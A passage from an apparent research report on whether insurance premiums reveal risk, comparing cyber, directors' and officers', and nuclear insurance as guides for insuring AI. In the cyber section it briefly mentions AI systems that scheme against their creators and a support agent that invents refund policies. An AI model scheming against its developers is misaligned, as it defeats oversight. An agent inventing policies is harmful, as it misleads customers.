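| Extra cover for privacy notices and crisis management | + $7,500 × 0.17 | $15,877.95 |

This calculation does not take the company's security into account. A formula from California that Romanosky and colleagues reproduce would add a security factor. It multiplies the price by 0.80 to 0.90 if the company has a written security policy and reviews it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it does neither. If this factor were applied to the $14,602.95 above, the best answers would lower the total premium to $12,957 and the worst would raise it to $18,799. The difference of about $5,800 is smaller than the $6,800 the company pays for its higher limit.

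If a formula multiplied four such factors, each running from 0.8 to 1.2, the worst applicant would pay about five times as much as the best. Security could therefore affect premiums more than a single factor suggests, but the customer's size could still matter far more. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2019), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, found that some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, and that underwriters set many of the other adjustments at their own discretion, often between 0.75 and 1.25. The public filings give these ranges, but only the insurer and its customer know which number the underwriter picked.

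The discounts were also small compared with the cost of better security. Khalili and colleagues calculate that a technology company with a $7,500 base rate would save $2,625 a year if its security factor fell from 1.2 to 0.85. That would pay a security specialist earning $85,000 a year for about a week and a half.

### Reading losses from the prices

Woods and colleagues tried to infer risk from cyber premiums, as an outsider would like to do with AI premiums. They used 26 insurers' filings to collect 6,828 prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, varying only the insurer, the limit and the deductible. The extra charge for raising a limit from $1 million to $2 million depends on how likely the insurer thinks a loss above $1 million is, so a full set of prices implies a distribution of losses. The researchers searched for the distribution that best explained each insurer's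 prices. The most successful type of distribution missed the actual prices by an average of 22 percent.

The curves, averaged across the 26 insurers, imply that the retailer has a 2.3 percent chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. This estimate is useful given how little public data exists on the risk, but it assumes that insurers' loading is a constant multiple of expected losses.

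The implied average loss is much less believable. It comes to $428,000 a year, while one of the insurers would charge this retailer about $5,000 for $1 million of cover. More than half of the $428,000 comes from losses of between $1 billion and $10 billion, and almost all of that comes from one of the 26 curves. A retailer with $50 million in revenue could never pay such a sum. Only one of the insurers sold limits above $50 million, so the prices contained almost no evidence about losses that large, and the curves in that range are extrapolations. Premiums for AI policies with $25 million limits would contain equally little evidence about a billion-dollar accident.

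The method also can't distinguish a secure retailer from a careless one, because Woods and colleagues set every security factor to 1. The real values depended on an underwriter's judgment.

### The ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020

Insurers did not expect the surge of ransomware claims they faced in 2019 and 2020. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) reports that U.S. cyber premiums outside the surplus lines market totaled $4.6 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2019 figure.

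Earlier prices had shown little sign of the coming rise in risk. Woods and colleagues found three insurers that had updated their rates for the same policy. One cut its price sharply in 2018, another cut its price by more than 40 percent after nine years, and the third raised its price slightly. Three insurers are a small sample, but two of them were charging less shortly before the risk grew. When premiums then jumped, a company's premium could double even if its security had not worsened.

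Trout defends the insurers' record by blaming the excess losses on the pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen and which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. This can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say. Trout's better evidence is the loss ratio, claims as a share of premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's ratio for cyber policies that year was only 32.4 percent. The ratio rose steeply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level.

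A good loss ratio means the insurer collected enough money in total. Suppose it charges two companies $10,000 each and expects claims of $1,000 from one and $9,000 from the other. Its expected loss ratio is 50 percent, which is on target, but the second company pays the same price as the first despite being nine times as risky. Trout accepts that loss ratios are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer. He also notes that exclusions and caps on catastrophic losses helped keep the market profitable.

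### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the reasons insurers failed to improve computer security also apply to AI. One reason is poor data. The law required companies to report thefts of personal data, but for many years it didn't require them to report most other attacks, and companies kept those quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore didn't know how often ransomware struck or what it cost. Their own claims records helped less than expected, because attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Most AI failures also go unreported, and a company whose network was attacked may never learn that the attacker used AI.

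Insurers also struggled to find out how secure a customer was. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection might catch both problems, but it costs money, and brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the process undemanding. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing business to one that sent a form. Schwarcz and Wolff write that most insurers instead relied on revenue and industry to set premiums, so companies learned that better security would hardly change what they paid.

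The lawyers who manage the response to a breach made it harder to learn from losses. Insurers often supply these lawyers, who try to keep the investigation confidential so that plaintiffs can't use its findings in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed people about the practice for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Some lawyers said they tried to keep risk assessments from highlighting glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. The Stack quotes the study's finding that investigators are often told to leave out "gratuitous language" about best practices. This can save an insurer money, since plaintiffs with less evidence win less. But the insurer's claims files may then not record which safeguards the customer had, and the insurer would need that information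 to price them.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to follow the same pattern as cyber insurers. They predict that insurers will base premiums on company size and industry, which may keep insurers solvent but will give companies little reason to make AI safer. They also expect insurers to spend money on limiting their customers' liability, perhaps through lawyers or token safeguards, without reducing the harm.

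Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should regulate AI directly, before harm occurs, by requiring companies to report incidents and to audit and test their systems. In cybersecurity, the US didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, two decades after California's breach law. They think the delay came partly from a belief that insurers would collect the data. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which AI safeguards to require. The case for mandatory reporting is stronger because it doesn't require knowing which safeguards are right, and insurers could use the data too.

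### Scanning and required controls

Trout (2026), who works for AIUC, replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. Trout writes that insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, partly through arrangements with the big cloud companies, which already hold much of the information. Insurers have also agreed on some controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack.

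These changes answer part of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, since a scan can find an exposed server that the customer forgot to mention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard practice.

There is little public evidence on whether these controls reduce claims. Romanosky told a federal advisory council in July 2022 that insurers didn't know which controls reduced risk most (*The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*). He suggested combining customers' application forms with their later claims. The broker Marsh McLennan made this kind of comparison in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). It found that companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems (hardening) were about one sixth as likely to have had a cyber incident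 as companies that didn't. Multi-factor authentication made much less difference. Even compared with companies that used it everywhere it mattered, companies without it were only about 1.4 times as likely to have had an incident.

The comparison relied on companies' own answers, and a company that hardens its systems automatically is probably better run in other ways, so hardening may explain only part of the difference in incidents. Still, the control that insurers are best known for requiring had one of the weaker links to fewer incidents. Trout gives no claims figures for individual controls. In June 2025 the research organization RAND was still calling for better collection of incident data, and it proposed a federal cyber insurance data repository as part of an effort to create a federal backstop (Livesay, 2025).

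Required controls also make the premium less informative, as AIUC's certificate does. If an insurer covers only companies that say they use multi-factor authentication, the price can't show which of them do.

### Charging for activity but not for care

Trout has another reply, which holds even if insurers never learn to tell safe AI from unsafe AI. Economists distinguish a company's activity, meaning how much of something it does, from its care, meaning the precautions it takes each time. A driver's activity is the number of miles they drive, and their care is how cautiously they drive. A premium based on size and industry doesn't depend on care but still rises with activity. Trout thinks that competition pushes AI developers to release products too fast and too widely, and that a charge that grows with use would slow them down.

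In an example with invented figures, two companies run AI agents. The careful company's agent causes an average of 4 cents of insured losses per task, and the careless company's causes 16 cents. The insurer can't tell the companies apart, so it charges both 10 cents per task. Each company is considering extra tasks that would earn it 7 cents apiece before insurance, and the premium makes both give them up. That is the right result for the careless company, whose extra tasks would each cause 16 cents of damage, but the careful company's would each have been worth 3 cents more than the harm they caused.

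Suppose that a 5-cent check on every task would cut the careless company's losses from 16 cents to 4. The check would prevent 12 cents of harm, but the company would still pay a 10-cent premium, so its insurance would give it no reason to buy the check. A crude premium is better than no charge for the harm if the main problem is too much careless use, but worse if it mostly drives out safe use.

The charge also has to grow with use, but cyber premiums grew slowly with the size of the insured company. In the rate tables behind the $15,877.95 premium, a financial institution with $100 million in assets pays a base rate of $5,000 for $1 million of cover, and one with $100 billion pays $45,000. Even if the larger institution raised its limit to $25 million, it would pay only about 80 times as much as the smaller one for 1,000 times the assets. Premiums would restrain a frontier developer even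 less, because the cover it can buy is so small relative to its revenue. Some proposals for AI agents recommend pricing by the number of tasks, which would follow activity more closely.

A premium of this kind is of little use for checking a safety profile, even if it restrains growth well, because it would stay the same if a developer removed half its safeguards.

### How far AI resembles computer security

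Insurers have one clear advantage with AI because many of its failures are accidents, while almost every cyber incident involves an attacker who adapts. A support agent that invents refund policies isn't trying to get past the insurer's checks, so if the agent stays the same, last month's error rate is a fair guide to next month's. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this in principle but think AI changes too fast for past data to help, except in narrow uses such as those that performance guarantees cover. Some AI failures also involve attackers, and Trout adds that his comparison might not hold for AI systems that scheme against their creators.

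Cyber insurers face accumulation risk too. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, made Netflix, Reddit and Twitter unavailable for most of a day. But a weakness in shared software such as Windows usually harms a company only after an attacker exploits it there, whereas a faulty model update could make thousands of agents fail at about the same time without an attacker.

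Khalili and colleagues argue that insurers should sometimes seek out this kind of dependence. Their model has a service provider, such as a cloud company, and customers who lose business when it fails. An insurer that covers only the provider gains little from making the provider safer. An insurer that also covers the customers saves on their claims, so it can afford to give the provider a larger discount for better security. In an example with one provider and one customer, the larger discount cuts the provider's yearly chance of a breach from about 0.30 to 0.24 percent. The same reasoning would favour insuring an AI developer together with the businesses that use its models. However, the paper assumes how much security each dollar buys, and it compares average profits without including the cost of the extra capital that such a portfolio would require.

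According to the paper, insurers also often ignored an outside provider's security when they priced its customers' policies. One factor in the paper's rate tables depends on whether a customer uses an outside provider and on the contract between them, but not on how secure the provider is. An AI insurer would make the same omission if it asked a deployer which model it used but never examined the model.

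Trout's most important claim is that insurers can test AI directly and cheaply. Testing models is more economical than inspecting networks because every company's network is different, while thousands of deployers use the same few models. An insurer could test a model once and use the results to price many policies, although it would still have to check each deployer's tools and permissions.

But insurers could have tested their customers' networks too. Security firms have sold penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, for as long as cyber insurance has existed. Some insurers asked on their questionnaires whether the applicant had commissioned one. Most didn't require their own because the tests were expensive next to a $15,000 premium and a competitor would insure the customer without one. An AI insurer will face the same pressure whenever a rival offers a same-day quote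 based on revenue and headcount.

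## Directors' insurance premiums as a measure of company governance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company over how they ran it. In one respect it is a closer parallel to AI insurance than cyber insurance is, because a researcher has tested whether its premiums reveal the quality of corporate governance, which companies praise in their own reports. Corporate governance means the arrangements that stop managers from serving themselves at the shareholders' expense. Shareholders find it hard to check a company's account of its own governance, and a D&O insurer that believes a false account can lose millions.

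### What the policy pays for

Nearly all American public companies buy directors' and officers' insurance. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith 2007) describes a typical policy as having three parts. One pays directors and officers directly when the company can't cover their costs, another repays the company when it does cover them, and the third pays when shareholders sue the company itself. The largest risk is a class action claiming that managers misled investors, who lost money when the truth came out. In the mid-2000s, a public company had about a 2 percent chance each year of facing a shareholder class action. The average settlement in 2005 was more than $24 million, but the median was $7 million.

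Policies exclude fraud, but many apply the exclusion only if a court finds that fraud occurred. Managers therefore have a strong reason to settle before a court rules, and insurers pay for some of the misconduct that their policies exclude. This makes the premium more informative, because an insurer that could refuse every claim caused by bad governance would not need to charge for that risk.

### Core's study of Canadian premiums

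In *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, Core (2000) used Canadian data because Canada required public companies to disclose details of their D&O policies. He collected the statements that 246 companies sent to shareholders for financial years ending between June 1993 and May 1994. Of these, 84 had no D&O insurance, and others had cover through a parent company or gave incomplete figures. That left 110 companies, which paid an average of 168,000 Canadian dollars for a limit of 26 million.

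Core modelled the premium as:

log(premium) = constant + governance features + business risks + unexpected cover

Unexpected cover is the part of the policy limit that the company's governance and business risks don't predict. The business risks are size, profitability, the chief executive's years on the board, past or pending lawsuits, American operations and an American stock exchange listing. Five of the nine governance features Core tested had a statistically significant link to the premium.

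| Governance feature | Difference in premium |
|---|---|
| Inside directors control 10 points more of the votes | 7% higher |
| Inside directors own 10 points more of the share value | 9% lower |
| Outside directors make up 10 points more of the board | 5% lower |
| 10 points more of the outside directors joined after the chief executive | 4% higher |
| Top executives have employment contracts | 42% higher |
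| Chief executive also chairs the board | Not significant |
| An outside shareholder owns more than 10% | Not significant |
| Executives get a payout after a takeover | Not significant |
| Company has takeover defences | Not significant |

Core combined the nine features into one score. A company one standard deviation below average, which is worse than about five in six companies, paid roughly 32 percent more than an otherwise similar company. Doubling a company's assets had about the same effect. Part of the 32 percent arose because companies with weak governance bought higher limits. At the same limit, the difference was about 23 percent.

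Core also checked whether the score reflected something bad for shareholders or only a greater chance of lawsuits. Earlier research had linked unusually high pay for chief executives to poor results later. In a sample of 208 companies, a score one standard deviation below average went with about 26 percent more pay for the chief executive. The part of the premium that business risks and the limit couldn't explain also rose with pay, but that link was weak.

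The 32 percent is probably too high, because Core chose the weights in the score to fit the same 110 premiums. The employment contracts are also hard to interpret. They may protect bad managers, but Core acknowledges that they may themselves cause lawsuits or indicate some other business risk. When he left out the contracts and takeover payouts, the other seven features were jointly significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

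A bigger limitation is that all nine features came from public documents, so an investor could have read them without knowing what the insurer charged. The insurer's own knowledge would appear in the part of the premium that these features don't explain, but so would pricing errors and risks that Core didn't measure. He also didn't check whether companies with higher premiums later faced more lawsuits.

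Gillan and Panasian (2015) found in *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance* that Canadian companies with D&O insurance were more likely to face lawsuits, and that the likelihood rose with the amount of cover. Cover can therefore help predict lawsuits, but this result does not show whether premiums can. The link may exist because managers who expected lawsuits bought more insurance, or because insured managers took less care.

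Core found that premiums were higher at companies where insiders had more voting control. But Gupta and Prakash found that companies whose insiders had more control than their shareholdings would suggest tended to have both lower coverage limits and better performance, which they attribute to managers' private knowledge of the risk. A small total premium could therefore mean that managers were confident enough to buy little cover, even if the insurer had no special confidence in them.

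### What underwriters look for

Between late 2004 and early 2006, Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the American directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance market, including 21 underwriters from 14 companies. The underwriters read applications and public filings, and they met senior managers under confidentiality agreements, so they could learn things that investors couldn't. An AI insurer could do the same if a developer gave it access to unreleased models.

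Underwriters cared less about formal arrangements, such as how many directors were independent, than about culture and character. Culture meant roughly whether people in the company followed its rules and whether bad news reached the top. Character referred to the managers' personal traits, and arrogance was a warning sign. One underwriter asked a manufacturer's finance chief whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer. The executive replied, "It was a small aquifer," and argued that the pollution hardly mattered. The underwriter concluded that the company was a bad risk.

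Insurers based their starting price on the company's market value, usually its industry, and often the volatility of its shares. Underwriters then adjusted the price for everything else. One broker thought their judgment could raise or lower it by as much as 40 percent. At one of the more quantitative insurers, a very poor score for the board added 10 to 20 percent. Baker and Griffith couldn't measure the overall effect of governance on premiums, and the actuaries they interviewed doubted that underwriters applied the same factors consistently.

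None of the underwriters described starting from the formula their company had filed with state regulators. One said their company used a very different formula and filed a traditional method partly to keep the real one private. If cyber insurers do the same, their public filings are a worse guide to what customers pay than they appear to be.

Competition also affected the price. One broker said a risky company could get a good deal from a certain insurer at the end of the month if the insurer hadn't met its sales target. Prices rise across the market after insurers suffer heavy losses and fall when new capital arrives. Interest in governance followed the same cycle. It grew after the Enron scandal and, according to another broker, was already fading by the time of the interviews. Baker and Griffith therefore advise comparing premiums only between companies that bought cover at about the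 same time.

The premium also understates how much worse the worst companies are, because policy limits cap settlements as well as the insurer's payments. Plaintiffs' lawyers would rather collect from an insurer than pursue executives' personal wealth, so nearly all cases settle within the limits.

### Why insurers rarely supervise their customers

Unlike property insurers, D&O insurers neither require their customers to take precautions nor help them do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Should D&O insurers have a loss prevention role?* (2007), which summarizes further research by Baker and Griffith. Core's study suggests this is because, when many insurers compete for customers, managers would rather pay a somewhat higher premium than change how they run the company.

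In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith partly blame the managers who buy the policies. Shareholders might benefit from an insurer that watched managers closely, but the managers choose the insurance and buy it partly to protect themselves. A similar problem could arise with AI if the executives who wrote a developer's safety profile also chose its insurer.

Verstein argues in *Changing Guards* (2022) that insurers tolerate bad governance because they can recover their losses from the same customer later. Suppose an insurer pays a $10 million claim and then raises the customer's premium by $2 million a year. It recovers the money in five years, so it has little reason to prevent the loss. Verstein would force companies to change insurers every few years. If this customer had to leave after two years, the insurer would recover only $4 million and have more reason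 to insist on reform.

*A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about this market, treats the idea as the latest of many theories from outsiders about how the industry should work. Rotation would also make premiums less informative in one way, because each new insurer would know less about the company. But if Verstein is right about how insurers recover losses, a high premium today may partly repay an old claim, even if the company has since replaced its managers.

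### Should companies have to publish their premiums?

*Uncovering a gatekeeper* (Griffith, 2006) proposed that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require public companies to disclose their directors' and officers' (D&O) insurer, along with the premium, limit and deductible for each type of cover. Griffith didn't expect companies to disclose this voluntarily. Investors could adjust the premiums for company size, industry and volatility, and treat what remained as the insurer's opinion of the company's governance. If they then paid less for shares in badly governed companies, managers would have a much stronger incentive to improve governance than a lower premium would give them.

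One objection to disclosure is that it would attract lawsuits, which Griffith was still answering in a 2008 exchange, *D&O Insurance and Securities Settlements*. A published limit would show plaintiffs' lawyers how much money they could collect and reveal part of the company's negotiating position before talks began. The worry is reasonable because nearly all cases settle within the limits. Gillan and Panasian found that companies with more cover face more lawsuits, which is consistent with the objection but doesn't show that disclosure was the cause. Since plaintiffs in federal court usually see the policy anyway, publication would mainly affect which companies they choose to sue.

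Publishing the premium without the limit would avoid most of this problem, but companies could then make themselves look better by buying less cover. Regulators could instead publish the full terms after a few years, which would reduce the danger but also make the information less useful as a signal.

Baker and Griffith later proposed that the SEC make companies disclose how much of each settlement and its defence costs their insurance paid, according to The D&O Diary. Researchers could then compare what insurers charged with what they later paid, which would help answer the question that Core's study left open.

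As of December 2026, the United States appears to have no general rule requiring public companies to publish their D&O premiums. New York is a partial exception, since its corporate law requires companies incorporated there to tell shareholders the insurer's name and the cost of the policy. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017) argued in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information* that these policy details already meet the SEC's criteria for disclosure. In Canada, the rule behind Core's data dates from the 1990s. The national form that Canadian companies now use for their statements to shareholders does not appear to require D&O premiums, so disclosure there may be largely voluntary.

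### How many premiums an outsider would need

Canada's rule let researchers compare many companies at once, which matters because a single premium is a very noisy measure. Even with all of Core's variables included, his model typically missed a company's actual premium by a factor of about 1.6. On the logarithmic scale he used, that is an error of 0.47, compared with a difference of 0.275 for governance one standard deviation below average. With 25 companies in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

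0.47 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.13

An outsider would need around 50 similar companies, with their policy terms, to detect a difference in governance that raised premiums by 32 percent. With that many companies, the estimated difference would be about twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

Thousands of businesses deploy AI, so researchers could compare deployers this way if their premiums were public, but there are too few frontier developers for the same comparison. The rising cost of Anthropic's directors' insurance, for example, could mean that insurers doubt its management, but a company preparing to go public would expect to pay more anyway because it will soon have many more shareholders who can sue.

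Even a full set of D&O premiums would measure governance only from the shareholders' point of view. A developer that took large risks with other people's safety could be well governed in this sense if it disclosed those risks to its investors and made them money, and its D&O insurer might charge it very little.

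## How nuclear insurers priced reactor accidents

Nuclear liability insurance covers the harm a reactor accident does to the public, a kind of harm that directors' insurance largely ignores. It is also the closest precedent for a premium that implied a higher risk than officials claimed. In 1981, consultants to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculated from premiums that insurers seemed to expect a serious accident about 50 times as often as a government study had estimated that a reactor core would melt. Trout cites this as evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe well with very little data.

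### Why the insurers needed a law

Reactors in the 1950s were very hard to insure because there were very few of them, they had no history of losses, and the worst accident could cost more than any insurer could pay. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the NRC, describes how insurers formed a pool in which each company took a share of every reactor's risk. The pool offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million.

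The insurance pool's $60 million was still far less than a disaster might cost, and electricity companies were wary of building reactors without more protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to reassure them and to guarantee money for victims. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from reactor operators, a change completed for large reactors by late 1982.

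A private policy for the site now pays first after an accident. Its limit has been $500 million since January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all large reactors share the rest equally, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the most they can owe at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. The Act allows a 5 percent surcharge if this isn't enough, which brings the two layers to about $16.3 billion. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the total as "more than $16 billion". This total is also the legal cap on liability, although Congress has committed to consider further help for victims if damages exceed it.

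For example, if an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the site's policy would pay $500 million and the operators would owe about $47 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

The private layer has not kept up with inflation. The original $60 million limit was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, but the limit in 2019 was $450 million. Insurers have become more comfortable with nuclear risk and pass less of it on to reinsurers, but they do not cover more of it per site after inflation.

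### American Nuclear Insurers and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) manages the pool, which had 23 member companies in 2019. ANI issues the liability policies for reactor sites and would collect the operators' payments after a large accident. According to ANI's *Insurance*, the $500 million limit applies to the whole life of a site's policy, not to each year.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, so the companies it insures own it. It first covered the cost of replacement electricity when accidents shut reactors for more than six months. It has since replaced ANI as the insurer of damage to the plants. NEIL also reinsures ANI, and in 2019 it carried 27.1 percent of the exposure under ANI's liability policies, so more than a quarter of the risk that operators transferred to ANI returned to a company they own.

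According to Trout, ANI's engineers inspect each site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nuclear premiums vary by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' reports. The available ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that works to improve plant operations. INPO usually keeps that index private, so the ratings could give outsiders some new information. But an insurer could produce much the same correlation with the NRC's reports just by reading them before rating a plant.

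In 1981 ANI's basic premium for a reactor's liability cover ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year and averaged $380,000. It varied mainly with the reactor's size and the number of people and value of property nearby, so a well-run plant near a city could easily cost more to insure than a badly run one in the desert. That is a sensible way to price liability, but anyone comparing the two premiums would have to remove the effect of location before drawing conclusions about safety.

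### Where 1 in 400 came from

In Trout's account, nuclear insurance pricing was "remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s", because insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years. (One reactor running for a year is one reactor-year.) The source for this figure is a study of a different question. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, examined whether operators could jointly insure the cost of dismantling their reactors. They needed to know how often an accident would force a reactor to close for good and leave it unusually contaminated. No insurer had published such an estimate, so they calculated one from premiums:

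chance of a major accident per year = (premium × share left after expenses × share of losses due to major accidents) ÷ (cost of a major accident to the insurer × adjustment)

The adjustment covers features such as refunds and the interest that insurers earn before they pay claims. For ANI's average liability premium, the consultants assumed that 70 percent was left after expenses, that major accidents caused 99 percent of losses and that each cost the insurer $73 million. Before the adjustment, this gives:

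$380,000 × 0.70 × 0.99 ÷ $73 million ≈ 0.0036, or 1 in 277

With a cost of $93 million, the result is 1 in 353. The consultants repeated the calculation for the other nuclear policies on sale and added the adjustment.

| Policy in 1981 | What it paid for | Implied chance of a major loss per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| ANI liability | Harm to the public | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| ANI property | Damage to the plant | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
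| Nuclear Mutual Limited | Damage to the plant | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
| NEIL | Replacement electricity | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

The best estimate for the two ANI policies is about 1 in 400, with a range from about 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. The ranges for the two mutuals are much wider because both could demand extra money from their members after an accident, so their ordinary premiums didn't need to cover the expected losses.

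The premiums date from 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so an estimate from that year can't count as a forecast of the accident. The calculation also relies on the accident for some of its inputs, including the 99 percent and the low end of the range of costs.

In 1973 Denenberg used the rate for the last $1 million of liability cover to derive a figure of 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues doubted his method because operators had to buy the full amount of cover, so the price of the last $1 million might mean nothing. According to ANI's own account, which Arceneaux and colleagues draw on, prices rose only modestly after Three Mile Island. If so, the consultants' method could plausibly have given a similar answer in 1978, but Trout cites no calculation from before the accident that gives 1 in 400.

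### Where 1 in 20,000 came from

The government's figure comes from the Reactor Safety Study, which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the task was daunting because a modern reactor had thousands of safety components. About 50 plants were operating, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting past releases. The team instead traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and combined estimates of how likely each step was. In 1975 they put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an error margin of a factor of five either way.

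The two figures describe different events. A core melt would normally close a reactor for good, so it would count towards the consultants' 1 in 400. But an accident could also ruin and contaminate a reactor without melting the core. The Reactor Safety Study did not try to estimate all the accidents that would badly damage a plant, and it assumed such accidents were much more likely than the ones it examined. Chernick and colleagues called the results "not strictly comparable". Trout calls the insurers' figure a core damage frequency, but the consultants did not.

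A large disagreement remains even after allowing for this. The consultants calculated that ANI would have needed to charge about $12,700 a year for liability if the government study was right and every core melt cost ANI its full limit of $160 million. Actual premiums were roughly 20 to 60 times as high. The study also predicted that most core melts would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property, which would justify an even lower premium.

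Chernick and colleagues suggested that the government study might have been too optimistic, the events might have differed too much to compare, insurers might have had other information, or the consultants' formula might have left something out. The formula may have omitted an extra charge for uncertainty, which the consultants assumed to be zero beyond what the expense figure already included. If insurers had doubled their premiums out of caution, the implied rate would fall to 1 in 800. To bring it down to 1 in 20,000, they would have had to charge 50 times their expected losses, so caution alone is an unlikely explanation.

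Outside reviewers had criticized the study in 1977 and 1978, before the premiums suggested a problem with the official figure. A review that the NRC published in 1978 found that the study overstated the accuracy of its estimates.

### Which figure the accident record supports

By February 1981, American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one accident of the kind the consultants considered, Three Mile Island. Counting only large reactors, the rate was one accident in 416 reactor-years. That almost matches the insurers' figure, but anyone could have calculated it by dividing one accident by the number of reactor-years. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of even one such accident in 517 reactor-years would have been only about 2.6 percent.

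In the almost 46 years since Three Mile Island, roughly 100 American reactors have run for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years without another accident like it. At the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about 11. Counting Three Mile Island, the overall record is one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is a twelfth of the insurers' rate and four times the government's. Because there has been only one accident, the average rate over the whole period could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000.

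The insurers' figure fits the worldwide record better. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,300. That rate is a third of the insurers' and 15 times the government study's. The count includes foreign reactors with other designs and regulators, which ANI's American liability premiums were never meant to cover.

Trout's evidence that the insurers were right is an NRC memo, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), which doesn't mention insurers. Taylor analysed near misses, estimated how close each came to damaging a core, and found that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s. He was confident about the trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level of risk, and Trout's comparison depends on that level. INPO had already disputed an earlier study based on near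 misses from 1969 to 1979. According to a letter from the NRC (1983), INPO thought the study had overestimated the rate of severe core damage by a factor of thirty, partly because it didn't account for repairs made after Three Mile Island.

The figure of 1 in 400 was probably reasonable for the reactors of the 1970s and much too high for the safer ones that followed. The 1981 premiums correctly implied that the official estimate was wrong. But an accident had already discredited that estimate, so the premiums are better evidence that insurers responded to new information than that they foresaw the risk.

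Later claims also weaken the consultants' assumption that nearly all of ANI's premium paid for major accidents. By the end of 2018, ANI had paid about $522 million for losses and expenses. Three Mile Island accounted for $71 million of that, or 14 percent before adjusting for inflation. Some of the rest came from sites other than reactors, but an outsider who made the consultants' assumption would still have overestimated how often the insurers expected a major accident.

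### What helped insurers set a price

Nuclear insurers don't have to predict whether a jury will find an operator careless. In a serious accident that spreads radiation beyond the site, ANI's policy waives most of the usual legal defences. Victims then have to prove only that the release caused their injury or damage, which makes the operator strictly liable in practice.

The policy also covers almost anyone who helped cause the accident, including the reactor's suppliers. Other countries often let victims sue only the operator. The American system reaches a similar result because one policy pays regardless of who is to blame. An AI developer's contract, by contrast, can shift most of a loss to a deployer with a different insurer.

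Nuclear insurers aren't under competitive pressure to skip inspections, as cyber insurers were. The Act requires operators of large reactors to carry as much private cover as is available on reasonable terms, and ANI is the only seller, so operators can't avoid its inspections by switching to another insurer. With fewer than 60 sites to insure, ANI can also examine each one closely.

The insurers have their own money at stake. Members of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) kept 66 percent of the liability exposure in 2019, up from 31.1 percent in 1998. But ANI has long refunded part of the premium years later if losses are low, so overcharging costs its customers less than it would elsewhere. A high premium is therefore weaker evidence of a high risk.

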